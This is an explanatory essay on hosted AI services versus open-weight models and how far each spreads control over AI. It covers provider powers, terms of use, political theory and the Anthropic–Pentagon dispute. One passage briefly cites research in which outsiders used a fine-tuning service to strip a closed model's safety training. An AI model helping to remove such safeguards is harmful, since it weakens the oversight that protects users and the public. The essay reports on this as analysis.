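# Hosted AI Access and Open Weights: Does Wide Use of AI Spread Control?

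## How people reach AI models and who holds the controls

Most people who use artificial intelligence (AI) use it as a service. An app sends what they type or say over the internet to a data centre, where a model computes an answer, and the app then delivers it. A model used this way is a *hosted model*, and the company that runs it is the *provider*. Some developers publish their models for download, so people can run copies themselves. Others offer only hosted access, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT and Google does with those behind its Gemini app.

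The distinction matters for the hope that wide use of AI will spread power more or less by itself. If a single company, government or faction within one had sole command of a very capable AI, it might gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody else could check it. On this view, if everyone has a capable assistant, the group's rivals and critics have help of much the same quality, so no one gets far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

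The objection is that users of a hosted model have access to a service but don't hold the model itself. Their assistants all run in the provider's data centres, and the provider keeps four powers over them, referred to here as the *four levers*. It can revoke access for one customer or for all. It can monitor use, including by reading what people send. It can change how the model behaves while keeping the same name. It can also set the terms, such as the price, the countries served and the prohibited uses. If the objection is right, the number of users is a poor guide to how widely control has spread, because one company may hold the levers for all of them.

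### How many people use hosted models

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Google announced on 11 August that its Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users (*More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*, 2026). The app had gained 350 million users in a year (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, repeated the 1 billion figure when Alphabet published its results in October (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

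Adding the two numbers together would not give a meaningful total, because one is weekly, the other is monthly, and many people use both services. Each company also decides whom to count. Google's total includes everyone who uses the Gemini app across its ecosystem, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users*.

Businesses also build hosted models into their own products through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to a model. OpenAI had more than two million business customers by its own count earlier in 2026, CTV News reported. API traffic is measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Google's API traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October, up 40% in three months, according to Rijo. OpenAI reported more than 15 billion a minute earlier in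 the year, when ChatGPT had a little over 900 million weekly users. The figures are from different dates, so they can't be used to rank the two companies, but they show that a good deal of hosted use happens inside other firms' software, where people may not know which model they are using or that they are using one at all.

### The path of a request

Suppose a tenant pastes a rental contract into a chatbot and asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit. The app encrypts the text before sending it to the provider, to protect it from eavesdroppers on the network. The provider can ordinarily still read the contract, because its machines decrypt it to give the model the plain text it needs to compute an answer.

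The provider first checks the account. Someone using the app has logged in, while a business's software sends an API key, a long secret code that identifies the customer. At this point the provider can revoke access by closing the account, and it can reject requests from countries it does not serve. It can also cap how many requests an account makes in an hour and reserve some models for customers it has vetted. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI opened two tiers of a cybersecurity service called Daybreak to "approved defenders", according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

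The text then passes through filters, which are usually smaller models that score it for signs of forbidden use, such as a request for help in building a weapon. The filters enforce the provider's terms with a refusal, a warning or a flag for a human reviewer. A filter has to read the text, so the monitoring lever also operates at this point. The provider often adds its own standing instructions before the tenant's question, for example about tone or topics to avoid, and the tenant does not normally see them. In *Beyond Release*, a study of what people need to use an AI system in practice, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) warn that an interface can hide such layers. A user may then mistake the effect of a content filter for a limit of the model.

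The system then has to pick a model, and one name on the menu may cover several. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower one for harder reasoning, and a router that chooses between them. The router considers the type of conversation, how complex the task looks, whether it needs tools such as web search, and what the user has explicitly asked for. The tenant's question might therefore go to the fast model, while a longer version of the same question goes to the slower one. The provider can also change the tenant's answers by adjusting the router's rules, without altering either underlying model. This is one way to use the lever of changing the model, and it is part of why Afridi and colleagues find "the model" and "the deployed system" hard to separate.

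The other place is the model itself. A language model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers that the developer set in training. To answer the tenant, the provider's chips run the text through a long series of multiplications and additions with those numbers, producing the reply one token at a time. Everyone using the same model at a given moment uses the same weights, so if the provider retrains them, replaces them, or rounds them off to save memory, the assistant changes for all of them at once.

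The reply may pass through another filter before the provider sends it. The provider usually also logs the exchange for billing, finding faults and investigating abuse. Logs let the provider monitor past use, since staff can examine exchanges that no filter flagged at the time.

The fourth lever is setting the terms. The tenant accepted them at sign-up, and the account check and the filters enforce them, so this lever has no separate step on the path.

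People often reach a model through another organization's app. A tenants' association, for example, might offer a contract-checking app that passes each question to the provider through the API. The association then has some control over how tenants use the model, and the provider has some control over the association. If the provider closes the association's account, every tenant who relies on the app loses it at once, even if none of them broke a rule.

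### Endpoints, snapshots and aliases

A developer that builds on a hosted model sends its requests to an *endpoint*, which is one model run by one provider at one address. Each request specifies either a *snapshot*, which is a dated version that is supposed to stay fixed, or an *alias*, which is a name the provider can point at a new version at any time.

OpenAI's "chat-latest" is an alias, a name that the company can point to different models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, on 24 November 2026 the company pointed it to the newest model available to paying ChatGPT users and told developers to expect regular updates to the underlying snapshot. It recommended its GPT-6.2 models for production software instead. A developer who had written "chat-latest" into a program in October was therefore using a different model by December without having changed any code.

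A snapshot is more stable than an alias, but only for as long as the provider runs it. OpenAI sorts its hosted models into three states: active, deprecated (it has announced a retirement date, and the model still works until then) and shutdown, when the model "no longer accepts requests through the standard API". OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down the snapshot "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07" on 10 December 2026. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification needed*, a customer whose product ran on that snapshot asked whether the alias "gpt-5-mini" would be shut down too. An alias can keep working after the snapshot it first pointed at is shut down, but with a different model behind it.

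After a shutdown, the provider may well still have the weights, but the customer has no copy and so cannot run the model.

### Four arrangements

Weights are data, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the social media company Meta, has about 405 billion weights. According to Solaiman and colleagues, they take up 405 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, and twice that at their original precision. Meta published the weights, which makes Llama an *open-weight model*. Others can download and run it under a *licence*, the legal text that sets out what they may do with the weights. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights private, so people can use it only as a hosted model.

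Who controls an AI model depends on whether its weights are open and whose machines it runs on. In practice, there are four combinations.

| Arrangement | Who can revoke access | Who can monitor use | Who can change the model | Who sets the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed hosted model | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Open-weight model on a third party's service | Provider, at its own endpoint only | Provider | Provider, at its own endpoint only | Provider, within the developer's licence |
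| Open-weight model on rented machines | Cloud company, by closing the account | User; the cloud company controls the hardware | User | Cloud company, and the developer through the licence |
| Self-hosting on owned machines | No outside party | User | User | Developer, through the licence |

The provider of a closed hosted model is usually its developer, and it holds all the controls. Some providers let customers make limited changes to the model through a service for *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a customer's own examples, but the provider can withdraw this access. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) cite research in which outsiders used such a service to remove a closed model's safety training. They note that a provider can detect and stop this kind of attack because the altered weights never leave its machines.

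The second arrangement looks the same to the user, who sends text to a company and gets text back. The company can close the account, read the text and set its own terms, just as the provider of a closed model can. It can also change what it runs, for example by *quantising* the weights, which means storing each number with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. Solaiman and colleagues note that such compression can reduce performance, so two endpoints listed as serving the same open-weight model may give answers of different quality. Unlike the provider of a closed model, however, the company does not have exclusive access to the weights. The developer may run its own endpoint, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does for its open-weight models, while other firms run theirs. A user turned away by one provider can look for another that serves the same weights, or download them.

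In the third arrangement, the user rents machines from a cloud company and loads the weights onto them. Many people who want to run a large model do this because the chips are expensive to buy (at least about $200,000 for Llama 3.1 405B in early 2025). The user now picks the version, decides when to replace it, and runs any filters and logs. But the user needs an account with the cloud company, which sets its own terms and can close the account. The cloud company doesn't handle each request the way a provider does, but it controls the hardware and is technically able to see what the machine is doing unless the user takes special precautions.

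The fourth is *self-hosting*, in which people run the model on computers that they own or control. Solaiman and colleagues call this local hosting and use "self-hosting" for rented machines as well, which blurs the distinction between owned and rented machines, the only one that matters for revoking access. On owned machines, they write, users are assured access to the same version of the model and don't depend on anyone outside. They list privacy as a benefit to the user and the inability to monitor malicious users as a risk, but both describe the fact that nobody else can see what the user does with the model.

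Toh and Jain argue that developers should not publish the weights of the most capable models. They list what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor usage, impose rate limits, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, they write, the developer loses all these powers over that copy. People who favour open weights can accept this description of the technology and still dispute what should follow from it. The list does not include the licence, which is the part of the fourth lever that still applies after a download. The licence is much weaker than the listed powers, because a developer can take a licensee to court if it learns of a breach but has no technical means of stopping the copy from running.

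The "user" in the last two rows of the table can be an organization. For example, a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't depend on outside providers, but it becomes the provider for its doctors. It can close their accounts, read their questions, replace the model and set the rules for its use.

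## Arguments on why wide use can leave control concentrated

The case against relying on wide use starts with an old argument in political philosophy, which implies that users have a problem if their provider could close any account for any reason. The argument applies even if the provider has never closed an account, gives good answers at a fair price, and has nobody on its staff reading users' messages.

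### Power that nobody uses

The argument belongs to the *republican* tradition, which goes back to Roman ideas about citizens and slaves. The philosopher Philip Pettit restated it in *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple* (2002). He defines freedom as the absence of *domination*, which means being subject to someone else's arbitrary power to interfere, even if that person never uses it. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to follow the interests that the affected person would readily declare. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone, but only by choice.

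The rival view holds that people are free as long as nobody interferes with their choices, so the provider's users have lost no freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* tests that view with the example of a slave who learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side. His master interferes with him less and less, so the view implies that he grows steadily freer, which many people find hard to accept. A developer who learns to phrase requests so that they pass a provider's filter is in a much milder version of this position, because the developer gets more done but the provider can still change the filter at any time.

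Interference can also occur without domination. Pettit's example is a fair law, which restricts people but must serve the common interests of those living under it. A provider comes close to this if it closes accounts only for fraud, under a published rule, with an appeal to someone independent. A provider that has never closed an account but could do so without a reason dominates without interfering. Pettit considers domination without interference the worse of the two. He was answering the historian Quentin Skinner, who, on Pettit's reading, would call them equally bad. On either view, a provider's clean record is not enough to show that its users are free.

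In an earlier essay, which the political theorist Robert Taylor quotes in *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013), Pettit gave three conditions for this kind of power. One party must have the capacity to interfere, must be able to do so "with impunity and at will", and must be able to do it in certain choices that the other party is in a position to make. The four levers give a provider the capacity to interfere. The range of choices it can affect is small for someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and large for a firm whose product runs on the model. Impunity is harder to establish, because a provider that mistreats customers may lose revenue, face a lawsuit or get bad press.

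Several writers have applied the argument to technology companies. De Zwart, in *Freedom From Domination and Our Technological Predicament*, argues that Google and Facebook have arbitrary control over their users, and that the non-interference view doesn't account for this control because much of it is power the companies could use but haven't. *Digital Domination* (2025) makes a similar case about AI and concludes that people need ways to hold algorithms and their developers accountable.

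Critics have suspected since the eighteenth century that "non-domination" is just an obscure name for being secure against interference. If they are right, the importance of a provider's power depends on how likely the provider is to misuse it and how much harm would follow, so a power it will almost certainly never misuse may matter little. Republican theorists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people can be made more secure either by making the master a better person or by making him less of a master. A company with conscientious managers offers the first kind of security, which may not outlast a change of owner or a bad financial year.

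Philosophy can't settle the whole dispute, because anyone who thinks unused power matters little needs to know how often providers use their powers. Philosophical analysis can show only what those powers are and when they amount to power over somebody.

### Leaving and complaining

The best defence of hosted AI accepts Pettit's definition of domination but denies that it fits a competitive market. Taylor argues that with many buyers, many sellers and free exit, no firm can mistreat anyone at will or with impunity, because the victim goes elsewhere and the firm loses the trade. His main example is work. Anaconda Copper was for decades almost the only employer in Butte, Montana. Workers with a single employer have nowhere else to go, so they are at the mercy of its managers. He argues that if workers have many employers to choose from and cheap ways to move, the managers' discretion is no longer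 domination.

Taylor also considers a diner who orders the chef's choice at a sushi restaurant. The diner gives the chef much discretion, but isn't dominated so long as the meal promises to be worth the price, other restaurants are open and the chef serves sushi. Someone who lets a provider's router pick the model is in much the same position but, unlike the diner, can't see what was chosen for them.

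But his conditions are demanding. He notes that even in large cities, nurses may have only a few hospitals to choose from, and that these hospitals often agree on wages among themselves. He thinks any degree of market power may allow domination, so a market with a handful of AI providers could fail his test even if none of them is a monopoly.

Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), adapted from a speech to a European Parliament event, argues that leaving closed models is already expensive. It cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models take about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open ones are often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance. The speaker attributes this to lock-in, which occurs when applications come to depend on features that only one provider offers. When OpenAI changed its GPT-3.5 endpoints, hundreds of applications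 faced costly migrations. These migrations are better evidence of switching costs than the percentages are, since customers may also stay because they prefer the closed models. The 80% also covers all closed models together, so it doesn't show how much any one company controls.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes two ways customers can protect themselves. They can take their custom elsewhere (*exit*) or complain to try to change the firm's behaviour (*voice*). In 1980, Hirschman wrote that he had treated exit as generally costless unless people felt loyal, and voice as costly in time, effort and perhaps money. That still fits a casual chatbot user, who can install another app in a minute. But a business may find it easier to complain than to leave, because complaining takes an email while leaving means rewriting software and testing it again on a different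 model. The provider, however, has less reason to listen to a customer who can't credibly threaten to leave.

Voice has changed a provider's policy at least once. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, recounts that Anthropic had a policy that allowed it to silently degrade some responses to users who appeared to be training competing systems. Researchers objected and the company reversed course, which supports the view that reputation restrains providers. Konwinski instead sees the problem as the company's assumption that the decision was its to make, which is close to Pettit's view. The critics also had to know about the policy before they could object, and neither exit nor voice does much against a change that users haven't noticed.

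Contracts can help by setting notice periods and requiring a provider to compensate anyone it cuts off. But they don't bind governments, which may override the provider.

### Hubs that governments can use

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), explain how private companies can give states this kind of power without meaning to. Economic networks tend to grow a few *hubs*, points with far more connections than the rest. Newcomers join where others already are, a service may gain value with each extra user, and central firms learn faster than their rivals. Companies build hubs because hubs are efficient, but a government with legal authority over a hub can then collect the information passing through it. Farrell and Newman call this the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could watch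 everyone else. The government can also limit or penalize other people's use of the hub, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

To cut other countries off from a hub, a state needs both authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the order. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could both monitor bank messaging, which runs largely through a service called SWIFT, and cut countries off from it. The United States could also monitor internet traffic, but in 2019 it had no institutions for demanding that companies cut other countries off.

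Export controls seem to give a government a way to cut off access to hosted AI. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Customers in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy, and neither competition nor reputation kept one government's decision from cutting off their access.

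The comparison with SWIFT is imperfect because a bank has to use the messaging service that other banks use, while a person asking a chatbot about a rental contract doesn't need the one other people use. AI has hubs mainly because building the best models is so expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind such systems. Users can therefore leave an AI hub more easily than a bank can leave SWIFT if there is an alternative, but few newcomers can afford to build one.

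In another respect, hosted AI gives those who control it more power than a messaging network such as SWIFT, which carries what its members write. A hosted model writes the reply itself, so whoever can change the model can influence what people read. Neither the panopticon effect nor the chokepoint effect includes this kind of influence.

Farrell and Newman were writing about states. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Drezner defines the same condition for any "actor" that exploits its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, which would include a provider. But a provider depends on its customers' money in a way that a government cutting off foreigners does not.

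Farrell and Newman dispute Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's older view that networks would have several hubs and that imbalances would shrink as rivals filled the gaps. But they make an exception for commodities that have many suppliers and don't need a shared network. Whether control of AI stays concentrated depends largely on whether AI becomes such a commodity. If dozens of firms in different countries serve models that are about equally good, no single firm is much of a chokepoint. But if only a few companies in one or two countries have the best models, other suppliers will help only users who can make do with weaker ones.

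### Four things to spread

People who speak of "democratising AI" often mean giving more people access to it. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separate four meanings of the term: spreading AI's use, development, profits, and governance. They warn against equating the term with accessibility. They give governance the main role because the other goals can conflict, and somebody has to decide between them.

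Hosted AI does very well on use. It does less well on development, since outside firms can build products through an API but only the developer can train the underlying model. The revenue figures that Brookings cites suggest that the money goes mostly to companies with closed models, though revenue isn't profit and firms that build on those models earn something too. Hosted AI does worst on governance, because using a model gives nobody a say in how the provider uses the levers.

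Open weights would spread development further, but they don't automatically spread governance. A person who downloads a model controls only that copy. Dispersing control can also conflict with governing AI democratically. If the public voted to ban a dangerous use of AI, the government could enforce the ban far more easily through three providers than across thousands of private copies. Keeping a model behind a provider's controls to limit misuse is called *structured access*.

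### How many users one decision can cut off

One way to measure how far control has spread is the *cut-off share*, the largest share of users whose access any one actor can end with a single decision. It can be measured immediately after the decision or once users have had time to switch.

In a hypothetical market of 100 users who each rely on one service, three providers of closed models serve 50, 30 and 20 users. The largest provider can cut off 50 users, and a government with authority over all three can cut off all 100.

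Suppose four companies host the same open-weight model for 100 users, split 40, 30, 20 and 10. The largest host can cut off 40 users at once. If 60% of them move to another host within a week, 16 are still without service, so the share of all users cut off falls from 40% to 16%.

Part of that result does not depend on open weights. If 60% of the largest closed provider's users could also switch within a week, 20 of its 50 would remain cut off, which is not much worse than 16. The advantage of open weights has to come from a higher switching rate. A customer of one host can find the same model at another and keep the instructions and tests written for it, while a customer of a closed model has to adapt to a different one. If only 20% of the closed provider's users manage that within a week, 40 of the 50 are still cut off.

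The actor with the largest cut-off share can change over time. Suppose the provider with 30 users serves only people who depend on fine-tuned models that exist nowhere else, so none can switch within a week. It can then cause a loss of 30 that lasts the week, while its bigger rival can cause a loss of only 20 because 60% of its users can switch in that time. The general rule is to multiply each actor's share by the fraction of its users who can't switch in time, and take the largest result.

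Switching providers does not help users of closed models if a government has authority over every provider. With open weights, people can look for a host abroad or run the model themselves, and the loss after a week depends on how many can do either.

The same question gives different answers for the other levers:

- **Monitoring.** The largest closed provider can read the requests of 50 users, and the largest host those of 40. Switching stops the old provider from collecting more, but it keeps whatever logs it already has, and the new provider starts its own.
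- **Changing the model.** The numbers are again 50 and 40, but users who don't notice a change have no reason to leave, so the share may not fall at all. The open model's developer can't alter copies that the hosts already hold. It did, however, shape the answers that all 100 users get, because every host runs the same weights. A bias trained in before release reaches everybody.
- **Setting the terms.** One closed provider writes the rules for 50 people, and a host for 40. The developer's licence applies to the open model at all four hosts. If rivals adopt the same terms, as Taylor's hospitals did with wages, a user who leaves over a rule finds the same rule elsewhere.

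The cut-off share does not measure quality or price, so someone who moves to a weaker model at twice the price counts as having switched successfully. The share also gives a hospital and a casual user the same weight, unless it is based on requests or patients instead of accounts.

It can also miss shared dependence on chips. If the hosts with 40 and 20 users rent machines from the same cloud company, that company can cut off 60 people at once, although it serves none of them directly. Switching also requires spare machines. When 24 people leave the largest host, the other three, which had 60 users between them, must take on 40% more users within a week. If they have no spare machines, the 60% switching rate is unachievable. This is one reason to take seriously the claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that open weights shift power to whoever owns the chips.

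## What providers' terms of use permit and forbid

A provider's terms of use are a private contract, but they resemble legislation more than a negotiated deal. The company writes them, applies them to everyone who signs up, decides who has broken them, and can change them later. An individual user can only accept them or go without the service.

An *acceptable use policy* lists what people may not do with a model. Websites, digital platforms and providers of public computers adopted such policies long ago, before generative AI (Klyman, 2024, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*). AI developers make theirs binding by writing them into the terms of service or into the copyright licence that comes with a model.

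### Two consumer contracts

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover individual users of its assistant, Claude.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses (examples) | Illegal, harmful or abusive activity; passing off output as human work; using output about a person to decide on their credit, job or housing | Illegal activity; deceiving people; unauthorized access to systems; relying on Claude to trade securities |
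| Building rivals | No using output to develop competing models | No developing competing products or services, which includes training any AI model |
| Countries and owners | No use in countries under US embargo, or by people and firms under trade restrictions | Only in countries on Anthropic's list; no firms under the control of owners in excluded countries |
| Grounds for suspension | Breach of the rules, a legal duty, or use that "could cause risk or harm" to anyone | None required |
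| Notice of suspension | None promised, except to inactive users | None promised |
| Notice when a service ends | Yes, with a refund of prepaid fees | Anthropic "will strive to" give it |
| Appeal | To OpenAI's support team | Through Anthropic's support centre |
| Changes to the terms | 30 days' notice if a change materially harms the user; otherwise effective on posting | At Anthropic's discretion; continued use counts as agreement |
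| Most the company will pay | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |

OpenAI needs a reason to close an account and Anthropic doesn't, but the difference is smaller than it looks because OpenAI itself decides whether someone's use could cause harm. Both companies hear the first appeal themselves. OpenAI's users can then take a dispute to an outside arbitrator, who must be a retired judge or a California lawyer. Arbitration does limit the company's discretion, though not many people would use it over a chatbot subscription.

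Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and neither company accepts liability for lost profits, except where local law overrides the contract. OpenAI's users also agree not to bring class actions. If the same lawyers file a thousand similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service handles them in 20 batches of 50. A business that loses a week's sales because its owner relied on a personal account would therefore have little to gain from a claim.

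Users are also responsible for things that only the provider controls. OpenAI makes users responsible for ensuring that their "content" does not violate the law or its terms, and it defines content to include the model's replies. A user could therefore violate the terms because of something the model wrote.

The ban on building rivals matters most to who ends up with control. OpenAI assigns users whatever rights it has in the model's output but forbids them to use it to develop a competing model. Anthropic's ban is broader. Its usage policy of 12 November 2026 also forbids training other models on Claude's output without the company's authorization, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. The companies want to prevent *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers to gain some of its ability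 without paying for the original research. That is reasonable, but distillation is also one of the cheaper ways for a newcomer to catch up. If everyone obeyed the ban, a billion people could use hosted models without any of them using the answers to build an alternative.

Businesses that build on an API sign different contracts and get somewhat better treatment. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) promise, with exceptions, to cover API customers against claims that a model's output infringes somebody's intellectual property. Anthropic promises to email customers when it changes its commercial terms, its usage policy or its list of countries. But OpenAI's service terms are a web page that the company updates itself, and they override the customer's agreement wherever the two conflict.

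### How a written rule takes effect

A provider that forbids help with making biological weapons can start enforcing that rule before anyone uses the model. Klyman reports that developers frequently filter training text to remove material relevant to forbidden requests. Many also say they use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* to make violations less likely. In this method, people judge a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. After this training, the rule is part of the model's weights, and nobody can look it up there.

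The next two layers are the filters that check requests and replies, and the provider's power to warn users or close their accounts. Each layer looks different to the user. Missing training data leads to a vague or wrong answer, which looks like ignorance. A model trained to refuse tells the user that it is declining. A filter may block a reply, or it may only record a score, which the user doesn't see. A warning or a closed account is easily noticed. This last layer is also the only one with a formal remedy, because the appeals in both contracts concern suspended or closed accounts.

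Rules written for the general public can restrict people they were not meant to restrict. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Judge Rita Lin described the episode in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US government. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and outside partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work. Nothing in the record suggested that the CDC was unhappy with the result. A small laboratory with the same problem would probably find it harder to get a model adapted.

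Other rules are very hard to enforce by technical means. A landlord who has ChatGPT choose between two applicants for a flat breaks OpenAI's terms, but a filter can detect this only if the request makes the purpose clear. It is also hard to catch a company that saves a model's answers and trains a rival model on them a year later. The provider may notice an unusual pattern of requests, but the forbidden training takes place on computers it doesn't control.

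Contracts are good evidence of the powers a provider has reserved, but not of how often it uses them or whether it treats similar users alike. OpenAI expressly reserves the right to enforce a rule later even if it lets a breach pass, so the landlord who has picked tenants this way for a year without trouble can't conclude that OpenAI allows it. To find out how evenly a provider enforces its rules, someone would need to know how many warnings it issues and accounts it closes, and compare what happened to users who did the same thing.

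The published rules do not apply to everyone. Judge Lin recorded that the companies that supplied Claude to the US military had agreed to a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Someone surveying only public documents would not have found this difference.

### Rules about who the user is

Users can comply with most rules by changing their behavior, but not with rules about where they live or who owns their company. OpenAI's exclusions refer to embargoes and trade restrictions set by law, while Anthropic keeps its own list of supported countries.

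A company in an excluded country can get around a list of countries by signing up through a subsidiary elsewhere. To close this gap, Anthropic announced in 2025, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, that it would no longer serve organizations whose ownership puts them under control from places such as China, "regardless of where they operate". This includes any firm in which companies based in unsupported regions directly or indirectly own more than 50%.

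A software firm in Singapore that is 60% owned by a company in Shanghai can't use Claude, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore and it would use the model only to answer customers' emails. If the Shanghai company cut its stake to 40%, the firm would pass the majority test, but it might still fail the broader test if the remaining stake gave the Chinese owner control.

Anthropic's reasons concerned strategy more than any particular customer's conduct. It argued that such firms could use its models to advance their own AI development, including through distillation, and then compete with companies in the United States and allied countries. It presented the change as part of its commitment to make AI "advance democratic interests". Ownership is easier to check than intentions, but it is a crude proxy for them, and the harmless firm in Singapore loses access because of the risk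 posed by others. That firm can find another provider or run an open-weight model, so the rule also gives it a reason to support Anthropic's competitors.

In terms adapted for US government buyers, Anthropic limits use of its services to what its usage policy permits and to the countries on its supported list. One buyer refused to accept those limits in 2026.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

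US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used special versions named Claude Gov. Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security problem at first. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

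That autumn, according to Judge Lin, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows surveillance on a scale that existing law wasn't written to address. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin observed that the two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second implies that it is essential to national security.

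Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and accused it of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, including business unrelated to defence. The formal designations came on 4 March, under two laws. That same morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a draft contract.

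The government argues that a supplier should not have a veto over a state. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, made this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argued that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty about operations if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its prohibitions. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use. The Pentagon's complaint resembles Pettit's, with the state as the dependent party, because Anthropic hadn't stopped an operation but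 officials feared that it could. Unlike Amodei, the elected officials in the dispute also answer to voters.

Anthropic argues that a manufacturer may say what its product isn't fit for, and that a dissatisfied customer can buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported the company in court and called the sanctions retaliation for Anthropic's public refusal. On this view, the government went far beyond switching suppliers by trying to stop other firms from dealing with Anthropic.

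The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that many other vendors had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. One company's rule can restrain a government only if the government needs that company or the other companies insist on the same rule. Punishing the first company to refuse makes the others less likely to insist on it.

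How much control Anthropic had over its models became a central issue in court. Judge Lin found that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, nor "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. A safeguard in Claude Gov recorded risk scores, but the company couldn't read them and the safeguard couldn't block anything. Anthropic had therefore given up three of the four levers for any model already deployed, and held the fourth only nominally. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. She also found that the government had misused the first of the two laws, which Congress passed in 2010 to address sabotage and subversion by an "adversary".

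The second law, from 2018, is broader, and challenges to it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September that court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. In answer to the point about control, the majority wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to a news site's account of the opinion, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon will want new versions, and Anthropic trains each of them. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. It also rejected the free speech claim, reasoning that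 the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, which would exclude a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Her warning seems the more serious long-term worry, because the majority's reasoning about future versions would apply to almost any developer that keeps training its models and doesn't accept every lawful use.

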